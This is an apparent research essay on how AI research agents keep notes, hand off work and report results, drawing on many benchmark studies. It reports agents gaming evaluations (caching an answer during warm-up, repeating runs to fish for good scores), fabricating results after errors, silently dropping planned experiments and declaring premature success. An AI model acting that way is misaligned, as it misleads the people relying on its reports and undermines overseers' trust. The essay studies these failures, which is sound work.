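Software can fill in every column except the last without the agent's help. Somebody still has to realise that the first dataset is contaminated and mark all the runs that used it. The tracker also has no obvious field for the reason to tune separately or for the one-point standard.

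### What agents lose without their records

Chen and colleagues tested how much the shared files contribute by removing File-as-Bus from AiScientist, which ran on the open model GLM-5. On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, the average score fell from 33.73 to 27.32 out of 100. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of competitions in which the system won a medal fell from 81.82% to 50%.

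Without the files, the system still submitted valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. The files therefore mattered more for improving a solution over many rounds than for getting a first version to run. Among the PaperBench runs without the files, the higher-scoring ones also used many more implementation and experiment steps than the lower-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues think those runs used earlier evidence less efficiently.

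This is good evidence that a written record helps on machine-learning projects, but File-as-Bus also includes rules about who writes what and a map of where to look, and the ablation removed these along with the record. Even with all of them, the system earned only about a third of the available points on PaperBench. Newer models would probably do better with or without the files.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents reuse what they have learned during a run. They instructed their agents to keep an experiment journal and to commit, or save a version of the project, after each iteration. Near the middle of a run, the researchers had two agents continue from the same solution. One carried on as before, while the other started without the earlier conversation, the notes on disk or the comments in the code. The researchers then compared the scores of the next version that each agent saved.

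Across 32 tasks, six of the seven models scored higher with their retained experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, their gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 lower, mainly because it saved a few incomplete versions that earned zero, though experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. Retained experience let agents avoid known dead ends and reuse settings they had tuned, but it sometimes preserved a premature conclusion.

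The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from written notes, because the second agent lost both its conversation and its notes. Testing a third agent that lost only the conversation would show how much the notes helped. The tasks also had automatic scores, and the saved solution contained much of the research state. In a project like the filter study, an agent could still have all its code but forget what question the code was supposed to answer.

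Some harnesses cannot realistically run without memory. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness on 104 everyday tasks, such as finding information online and turning it into a report. They left memory on in every version because agents without it overflowed their context windows or lost too much state to finish. The basic version scored 0.771, and the score rose to 0.804 when they added a final check of the product against the original request. But the harness repaired the product in only about four tasks, so chance probably accounts for some of the improvement.

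### Fresh sessions with written handovers

Anthropic's two reports on long coding runs describe problems that occurred even though the harness already had compaction. In the November 2025 report, Claude Opus 4.5 often tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found undocumented code and had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it sometimes started a new session, saw that much of the application existed, and declared the job finished.

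Anthropic addressed the first problem by adding a progress log and a history of saved versions, and by asking the agent to leave the code clean and documented at the end of each session. The list of features addressed the second problem, because an agent that thought the work was finished could see which features still failed.

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic explains why a fresh session with a written handover could beat compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction shortened the history but continued the same session, and the habit could persist. A fresh session removed it, but the handover had to contain everything the new session needed, so this method could also lose information, as compaction could.

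Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the fresh starts as "dead weight" by then. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into sprints of one feature each. It kept the agent that writes a full specification before coding starts, because without this step the model built an application with fewer features.

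Anthropic also compared a single agent with a full harness by asking each for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's application looked finished, but its games did not respond to the controls because the code connecting the characters to the rest of the game was broken. The full harness produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. But it also had separate agents for planning and testing, so we can't tell from this one comparison how much the files they exchanged contributed.

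### How records fail

The simplest failure is that the agent never writes the important fact down, as happened with the half-finished features in Anthropic's runs. A harness can prevent this by saving everything. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window, and the model can reread any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The log would contain the filter project's reason for separate tuning, but the agent would find it only if it suspected there was something to look for.

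Agents can also leave useful records unused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished its runs with only 80.4% of the best score it had reached, while the other six models kept between 93% and 99%. Li and colleagues had told the agents to save every iteration, so the better version should usually have been available, but the agent may not have recognised that it was better.

Notes also become outdated, and this is worse when an agent keeps too many. In the filter project, the note "runs_a contains the final results" would have been true when the agent wrote it. 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's memory research, describes how two models took notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. It accumulated 413 files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them and won one of the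 game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, with strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have won more badges anyway, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better notes.

Notes do the most damage when they are wrong and the agent trusts them. In the same game, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, followed the note and kept getting stuck in the same way. It got out only after a process that Anthropic calls "dreaming", in which the model rereads old session logs while idle and corrects its notes, revealed the mistake by comparing the note with the log. A research agent that had wrongly noted that the training data contained no test questions could fail in the same way, since it would have no reason to check again.

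A note can be correct and still mislead an agent that applies it in the wrong place. Li and colleagues had models write down lessons from one task, then gave them those lessons for another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons were about checking constraints and undoing bad changes. With them, its average score rose by 0.093, and its runs with a score of zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. But Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a lesson about caching results to a task whose inputs rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had recorded, as useful knowledge, a way to exploit the evaluation. On a task that asked for a faster calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began.

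### Storage and skill

These failures suggest that storage makes integration easier but shifts part of the difficulty to writing and retrieving notes. When an agent writes a note, as when it writes a summary, it has to guess what later work will need. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes this problem. The agent must then recognise when an old note matters. Shallice and Burgess's patients, who formed intentions but did not act on them without a prompt, might also have failed to open a notebook unless someone reminded them.

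Li and colleagues compared short written lessons from an earlier task with access to that task's complete workspace. All three models they tested did better with the lessons. Storage is therefore not the whole problem, because selecting what mattered also helped. The comparison concerns transfer between tasks, though, and an agent continuing the same project would need more of the original files.

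Someone who doubts that this is a separate ability can reply that simple rules would fix most bad habits. In a guide for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic recommends telling the model at the start of a new session to read the progress notes, the list of tests and the version history, and then to run a basic test before starting anything new. Two similar rules that take little judgement to follow would have prevented two errors in the filter project. They would require a valid status for every result that enters a table and require the agent to reread the plan before it writes a configuration file.

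Li and colleagues provide some support for this view. They had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the harness for LongCat-2.0 by studying how LongCat-2.0 behaved on three tasks in which agents made software run better. After four rounds, the new harness relied on a few general interventions: find out what the evaluation rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and protect the best verified version. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but did not clearly improve on unrelated types of task.

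A bad rule can also make an agent's notes worse. According to 杨, Claude benefited less from its memory when Anthropic required it to record only failures than when it decided what was important. Newer models may need fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That could mean that the models have learned to do what the rules required, or that many of the rules had always had little effect.

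Rules work best for situations that recur in every project, such as starting a session or choosing a results file. They are less useful for deciding which of several hundred findings bears on the configuration the agent is about to write. A rule to record everything gets the relevant finding into the notes but makes it harder to pick out later. Some of the skill of picking it out may be ordinary judgement about relevance, which a stronger model would have more of, so better notes in newer models are not by themselves evidence for a separate ability.

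Researchers could test whether an agent struggles to record the right things or to use what is recorded by running the same project twice, once with the agent's own notes and once with notes by an expert who knew how the project had turned out. If the expert's notes removed most of the contradictions between stages, the agent's weakness would be in choosing what to record. If the contradictions remained, the agent would be failing to consult the notes or act on them, and better storage would not help.

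## Passing work from one agent to another

A progress file helps one agent resume its own work. Many research systems instead divide a project among several agents, so any fact one agent needs from another has to pass through a handoff.

The main reason to divide a project among agents is to keep each agent's context short. In the filter project, an agent that only builds the results table does not have to read the data-cleaning logs. Short contexts also save tokens, because an agent processes its whole context again at every step. Agents can work at the same time, and developers can give them separate roles, such as coder and reviewer, with different instructions and tools.

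Some of these benefits do not require several agents. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent gains as much from short contexts as a team does if it clears its context between branches of a task. Dividing the work also does little for an agent that can't do the individual steps. The expert-designed division of labour that helped GPT-5 so much raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

### What a handoff can lose

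Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine the messages between agents in 824 execution logs and sort the errors into four types.

| Error | Share of errors | Possible example in the filter project |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted result | 36.8% | The experimenter sends accuracy figures from the runs that trained on test questions |
| Missing item | 29.1% | The planner passes on the number of training runs but not the one-point standard |
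| Ambiguous reference | 27.3% | A message mentions "the final results" when two folders fit that description |
| Wrong role | 6.8% | The writing agent has to decide whether the data are contaminated |

The shares cover only the errors, so they don't show how often handoffs fail. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues, in which success on difficult programming tasks fell to about 25%. A single agent might also fail at such tasks, so that figure alone doesn't show how much handoffs reduce success.

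To prevent these errors, Lin and colleagues trained a small module that checks each message and generates a brief question if something seems wrong. It improved accuracy by at most 4.69% on five benchmarks. Either the module missed many handoff errors, or those errors were not the main obstacle on these tasks.

### When division pays

Theorists disagree about whether dividing work among agents should help at all. Tran and Kiela argued that a single agent should do at least as well as a chain of agents with the same budget, because a summary passed between agents can lose information but never add any. Anchan and Sen replied in October 2026 that this holds only if the agent uses a long context as well as a short one. In their model, long contexts make each step less reliable, but every handoff also carries a risk.

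They measure both drawbacks as losses. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is −ln(1 − ε), or about ε when ε is small. Losses add up over a task, and the task's chance of success is e^(−total loss).

Their illustrative task is to reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent takes 300. A step with c tokens in context has a loss of 0.002 + 0.000005c. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the loss, which is about a 2% chance of losing something essential.

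At step t, a single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so its loss on that step is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its total loss over L steps is

0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1)

Now suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. The first agent has a loss of 0.009. Each later agent has 1,700 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.0105, plus 0.02 for the handoff, so the chain's total loss is

0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1)

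Over 50 steps, the totals are 2.90 for the single agent and 1.50 for the chain, which give success rates of 5.5% and 22%.

| Steps | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

From the 12th transaction onward, the single agent's next step is riskier than a handoff and a new agent's first step combined. The chain of one-step agents overtakes the single agent only at 22 transactions, because the early handoffs added more risk than they removed.

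Handing over after every step is too frequent in this example. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/r), where h is the loss per handoff and r is how much the loss per step grows with each additional step. In this example, that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 steps. If accuracy did not depend on context length, r would be zero and a single agent would always do best.

### A test of the prediction

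Anchan and Sen chose those values only because they seemed plausible. They then measured both effects for the open model gpt-oss-20b to predict when a chain of agents that each handled five transactions would outperform a single agent. A single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000.

The researchers measured the loss from a handoff on a separate set of 100 ledgers. On each ledger, the model processed 12 transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. After correcting for context length, the researchers estimated a loss of about 0.036 per handoff, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18).

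These measurements implied that the chain would begin to outperform the other system at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. Anchan and Sen compared the two systems on 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

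The predictions are close, although Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis after the runs finished. They also tested only lengths beyond the predicted crossover, so they did not observe the crossover.

The task also suited handoffs unusually well. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number, but never to one more than 12 steps back. The notes listed the balance, every open hold and the last 12 transactions, so they had a place for everything the next agent could need. In a research project, nobody can list in advance everything the next agent could need.

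Even so, one agent's errors could cause errors in later agents' work. Some transactions charged a percentage of the current balance, so when an agent passed on a wrong balance, later agents usually got these fees wrong too. Anchan and Sen left fees out of the scores above because the errors came from the inherited balance. When they required the final balance to be exactly right, the chain succeeded on 10% of the longest ledgers and the single agent succeeded on none.

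### Taking over a half-finished repair

Agents on real projects often take over partway through a task, without a note written to help them continue. In *Handoff Debt* (June 2026), KC and Budathoki studied what the next agent needs in that situation. They interrupted an agent at 181 points during 75 software repairs, for example just after its first edit or first test result. A second agent then continued from the same files with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work.

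The first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, and each successor ran on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2. All three are open models. The table gives the share of repairs that passed the official tests and the median number of events (the successor's actions and the tool outputs it received).

| Information besides the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
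| Full log of the earlier work | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary in prose | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Notes with fixed fields | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

All three kinds of information saved effort, but their effect on success was smaller. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from either kind of note could be due to chance. The full log produced the largest gains. It made the first prompt about 12 times as long, but successors still processed fewer tokens in total because they explored less.

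At 61 of the 181 points, the earlier agent had already finished the repair, so its successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained and the earlier agent had not broken anything else, successors with only the files succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% when they had the kind of information that worked best for each model.

A poor handoff can probably do more harm in a research project than in software repair. In software repair, the next agent can reread the bug report, run the tests and work out what the previous one was doing. In the filter project, no test would reveal that the plan required separate tuning, so an agent that wasn't told about that decision might never know anything was missing.

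### When the record is complete

If handoffs fail only because information gets lost, passing on the entire history should solve the problem. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks, none of which involve research. In 300 of them, a model takes over a search for the code relevant to a bug. In the other 739, it continues an invented conversation, customer order or coding report.

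On the 739 continuation tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement 57.9% of the time when it received the full history, 52.1% with structured notes, 44.7% with only the recent part of the history and 42.8% with a prose summary. It succeeded 85.3% of the time when Li and colleagues told it what the state of the task should be.

GPT-5.4 had the full history but still had to work out which facts were current and what remained to be done. The gap between 57.9% and 85.3% suggests that this is hard even when nothing is missing. But the description of the correct state also gave away some of the answers, so the gap exaggerates the difficulty.

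A clear note doesn't always prevent a mistake either. In 19 order tasks, the notes recorded that an earlier agent had already updated the address. Across six models, agents repeated the update in 2 of the 114 runs with structured notes. None did so on the same tasks when they saw the recent transcript, but two cases are too few to show that the notes caused the repeats.

The advantage of structured notes also depends on the scoring. With the notes, all six models met every requirement on a larger share of tasks. When Li and colleagues added a check of the order's status, five of the six did worse with the notes than with the recent transcript, though most of those differences could be due to chance.

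With structured notes, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better than GPT-5.4 at finding relevant code but clearly worse at continuing earlier work. One general ability can't easily explain this reversal, so the rankings provide some evidence that integration is a separate ability. But the continuation tasks also tested tool use and structured reporting, and the difference may come from those skills rather than from keeping a project consistent.

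### How a rule becomes advice

Sometimes a fact is passed on in a handoff but no longer affects what the next agent does. In the filter project, "do not use runs_a, because test questions leaked into the training data" might become "runs_a may have some contamination". The writer would still learn about the problem, but might use the results anyway and add a caveat.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested handoffs between agents on office requests that lacked a necessary approval. In all 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent with the full record correctly identified the missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and a third agent chose what to do without seeing the original policy.

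When the handoff stated the restriction directly, the last agent never took a forbidden action. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened or lost the restriction 76.7% of the time, and forbidden actions followed in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarising weakened or lost the restriction more often, 97.2% of the time, but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of runs. Checking only the final action can therefore miss a defective handoff.

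Sun and colleagues also repaired 64 handoffs by restoring the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. They ran each repaired handoff twice, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related comparison, adding only the instruction to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. In the filter project, marking the first runs "invalid" might therefore work better than describing the contamination.

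These rates don't measure how often agents soften rules in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues set up conditions to encourage softening, and they had the last agent treat the handoff as authoritative and not stop because of caveats. They also didn't test research tasks or handoffs between people.

Agents rarely question what another agent tells them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. They found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some final reports described documents as "not provided" when no one had contacted the agent that held them.

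Agents can check one another when someone tells them to, as the lead agent did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In a project with many handoffs, dozens of agents running on Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, according to Anthropic. Over 11 days, they proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

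Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, so the agents were translating a known argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, told reporters that the result reveals nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents still had to break the argument into thousands of precise statements. In Anchan and Sen's model, with one handoff per theorem and a loss of 0.02 each time, the chance of completing a chain that long would be e⁻⁵⁹⁰, or practically zero.

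The agents avoided this by passing on work in a form that software could check. They used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each theorem has its own card, with a plain-language description and an exact statement that nobody can change after publication (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). An agent can prove a large theorem by relying on smaller statements that nobody has proved yet, and other agents can then work on those statements from their cards, without needing the conversations that produced them.

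### Did proof checking make the handoffs safe?

Proof checking stopped several of the errors in Lin and colleagues' list from reaching the final result. If an agent leaves a necessary condition out of a statement, the statement may be false and so impossible to prove. If the statement is true but too weak, the larger proof that relies on it fails. Either mistake wastes time but can't produce a false theorem. Lean also rejected a file in which the name "Gamma" could refer to two different objects.

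False statements could still waste a lot of work, so the agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. The log in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a false statement that passed one review on the last day. The reviewer had argued that one case was fine, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

Agents in earlier attempts also wrote Lean proofs, but proof checking was not enough to keep the project on track. They soon lost track of its state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success largely to Prove2Me's shared graph, which showed what remained to be proved. This supports the view that missing software causes many long projects to fail. But the platform also sped up proof checking and made earlier results easier to find, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

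The graph also did not make the agents efficient. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The final theorem was still correct despite this duplication.

Software can check that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics. Faithfulness matters less for intermediate theorems, which only have to support the final one. In the Fermat project, the crucial statement was a single line, and separate software confirmed that it matched the standard version.

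Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so the team also recompiled the entire proof outside the platform. No agent had to keep the whole argument in its context, so the project is good evidence that a system can integrate a very long piece of work, but weaker evidence that any single agent can.

### Which parts of machine-learning research have such a check?

Machine-learning research has useful automatic checks, but each one covers only part of what a later agent needs to know.

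| Handoff in the filter project | What software can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| From data preparation to training | The two datasets have equal numbers of tokens and contain no exact copies of test questions | Reworded test questions |
| From planning to coding | The agent tuned the learning rate separately on each dataset | A setting that the plan should have covered but did not |
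| From experiments to analysis | Every number in the table comes from a run marked valid | A run that someone should have marked invalid |
| From analysis to writing | The gain is at least one percentage point | Whether the reading questions were a good test of the filter |

Coding comes closest to mathematics in how easily work can be checked, because tests can reject a broken program immediately. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. An experiment is harder to check because repeating it costs money and can give a slightly different result. Two runs can also agree because both trained on the same leaked questions.

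The two projects also differ in how they handle dependencies. In Prove2Me, an agent that needs a different statement has to publish a new card, and the platform still tracks which proofs rely on the old one. In the filter project, nothing fails when the first runs become invalid, so a table based on them still looks correct. A harness could record which runs each table used and reject the table once an agent marks one of those runs invalid, but the agent would still have to recognise the contamination first.

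No comparable check exists for whether an experiment supports an interesting conclusion. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers would have rejected the papers even if every file had passed an automatic check.

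## Dropped experiments and reports that do not match the work

An automatic check can confirm that every number in a results table comes from a valid run, but it may not detect an experiment that the agent planned and never ran. The report can then mislead readers even though its table is correct.

Silent scope reduction means doing less than planned, or something easier, without saying so in the report. Distinguishing it from an open change of plan requires checking whether the plan changed and whether the report discloses the change. The filter project called for three training runs on each dataset, and it could have ended in four ways.

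| Did the plan change? | Does the report disclose a change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent completes all six runs and reports six |
| Yes | Yes | The computing budget runs short, so the agent does two runs per dataset and explains that it had planned three |
| Yes | No | The agent does one run per dataset and reports the two accuracies without mentioning the planned repeats |
| No | Yes | The agent drafts a note about missing runs, later completes them, and forgets to delete the note |

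Reporting single runs without mentioning the planned repeats is silent scope reduction. Readers might attribute a difference between two runs to the filter when it could be due to chance. The outdated note is also an integration failure, but it does less harm because it makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

The agent was right to remove the pages with leaked test questions, but its report should still mention the removal. Leaving it out would be an omission but not scope reduction, because the repeated runs added work. An agent that openly drops the baseline has been honest, but it can no longer answer the research question.

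### How a plan shrinks

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with six linked agents. Each agent had one job: proposing an idea, turning it into hypotheses, planning experiments, evaluating the output, deciding on revisions, or outlining the paper. Claude Code wrote the code, ran the experiments and turned the outline into a paper. Three attempts failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was good enough for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

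One of the failed projects was about world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. The idea was to train one by comparing the content of images instead of their individual pixels. The agent first had to reimplement Dreamer, an existing world model, as a baseline, and made an error. It kept simplifying the code instead of looking for the cause, until it had abandoned the idea that the experiment was supposed to test.

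In another failed project, the plan combined a world model with a search over possible future actions. Training had completed only 1% of its steps when it ran into platform limits. The agent then decided to rewrite the script around a simpler standard method, which it called "vastly more efficient".

Both agents clearly reduced the scope of their projects, and the agent in the second project announced the change while it was working. Neither project led to a finished paper, so nobody knows whether a paper would have disclosed the changes. Trehan and Chopra describe how later stages can lose such information. When the models evaluated results, they relied on report files from the coding stage instead of the raw logs, and declared success although the experiments had plainly failed.

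Some departures from these plans may also have been necessary. The plan for the Dreamer project assumed a fixed set of training data, but Dreamer has to collect new data as it learns. The evidence covers only four ideas and includes no systematic count of failures, so it can't show how common this kind of drift is.

A change of method is even harder to notice when the code runs and the names stay the same. One task in ARE-bench, where agents continue researchers' real projects, was to repair the training of a model called CylindFormer. Lin and colleagues compare two repairs that both got training to run again. One passed all 20 items on the checklist. The other passed 16, because it departed from a paper in the project folder that specified how the model should handle coordinates, label overlapping regions and calculate some of its losses. A component in the faulty repair was still called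 KPConv, after a method for processing three-dimensional points, but no longer did the computation that defines KPConv. Someone who searched the code for the name might have concluded that the method was intact.

### How often the paper and the files disagree

The most detailed figures come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They had three coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for 117 papers in total. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code, logs and results.

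| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of experiments planned | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Papers whose experiments did not match the plan | 20.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Papers that disagreed with the agent's own files | 5% | 31% | 77% |

Experiments did not match the plan if, for example, the agent named a baseline that was missing from the code or specified a test it never ran. A paper disagreed with the files if it gave different numbers or settings, or described components that did not exist. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on its projects, 4.1 hours compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues think it planned more than it could carry out.

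Neither percentage measures how often an agent silently reduced the scope of its work. For Codex, the percentages correspond to 8 papers that did not match the plan and 2 that disagreed with the files, so at least 6 papers departed from the plan without contradicting the files. Codex may have disclosed those changes, and it often described its papers openly as pilot studies, but a paper that never mentions a dropped baseline would also agree with the files. For Kimi Code, 13 papers did not match the plan and 30 disagreed with the files, so at least 17 papers misreported the work even though the experiments matched the plan.

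*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to improve on the best published methods. Of 188 projects, 96 had enough material for an audit. In 28 of those, manual checks found that the code or settings did not properly support the report. The most common problem, in 10 projects, was an algorithm that differed substantially from the one described. In 7 projects, information from the test data had leaked into training or tuning.

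Rerunning the code would have missed some of these problems. The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 projects, but in 8 of them the code contradicted the report. One report credited a better estimate of treatment effects to a particular technique, but the evaluation code used a different one. A failed rerun also does not prove that an agent misreported anything. In one project, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, so Shen and colleagues could not repeat the full experiment.

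Agents sometimes invent results when an experiment fails. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran experiments for ten research tasks. According to an AI judge that could read the code and logs, the results in eight of the ten came from synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, the agent often ran into errors or missing software and then generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to fabricate anything.

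Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now many generations old, and agents have since improved at related work. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. The four most common failures became rarer with stronger agents, but the problem has not gone away.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 of whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently discovered. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and had not seen the human researchers' paper. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not help.

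Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless technique more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their techniques in detail, although the techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Although these agents did extra work rather than less, underreporting the repeats had a similar effect to silent scope reduction, because readers could not tell how the agents had obtained their scores.

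### What logs and code reveal

Reviewers usually see only the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) investigated how much this hides by testing two autonomous research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task in which a hidden rule determines whether a sequence of coloured shapes is accepted. In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method would be expected to score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers.

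Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in only one of 20 runs, by one percentage point. Its code for that run used only part of the dataset. In another run, it made up its own data, citing faster training or prototyping in the log. It did not disclose this in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented data in several runs and did not always say so in its papers. In the filter project, an agent could test its models on 100 of the reading questions and report the accuracy as if it had used all of them.

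Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for methodological flaws in the systems' work. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in review scores. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's work an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the reviewer's estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviewers that could also inspect the files scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower. The two reviews used different reviewers and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

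A harness can include such an audit. *ARIS* (2026) describes a research system in which a different model checks the experiments for results that do not match any output file, unused code that the agent presents as part of the analysis, and claims that go beyond what the agent tested. But these checks start from the agent's claims or code, so they would miss a planned experiment that appears in neither. An auditor also needs the original plan to catch such an omission.

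### Forgetting, misjudging or concealing

There are three main explanations when an agent does less than it planned and doesn't report it: it may have forgotten the plan by the time it wrote the report, remembered the plan but not realised that the change mattered, or left the change out to look successful. Only forgetting is clearly a failure of integration. Misjudging the change is a failure of judgement, and concealing it is a failure of honesty that could occur in an agent with a perfect memory.

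The same paper could result from any of the three, but they make different predictions about what the agent would do in other conditions.

| Evidence | If the agent forgot | If it misjudged the change | If it concealed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning logs | The plan does not come up while the agent writes | The agent mentions the change and treats it as minor | The agent recognises that the omission makes the result look better |
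| A direct question, without access to files | It can't name the change | It names the change and calls it unimportant | It may name the change or deny it |
| The plan restated before writing | It discloses the change | It still leaves the change out | It still leaves the change out |
| A reward for disclosing every change | It still leaves the change out | It discloses the change | It discloses the change |

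Reasoning logs are the best evidence so far, and those from Epoch AI's test suggest that simple forgetting was not the cause. The transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating the runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye still leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or behaving incoherently.

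Logs are most useful if they cover the period when the model writes the report, because information about the experiments may be lost from its context before then, for example through compaction. Fable 5 can't have lost all information about its repeats, because it mentioned some of them, but Sol's omission is harder to interpret.

When one agent runs the experiments and another writes the paper, the writer may not have been told about the change. This could have happened in MLR-Bench, where Claude Code ran the experiments and another model call wrote the paper from its output. The fabrication itself was not a handoff failure, and forgetting is a poor explanation for it, because the agent invented the data in response to an error it had just seen. But if nothing in the writer's input identified the data as invented, the paper's failure to disclose the fabrication would be a handoff failure.

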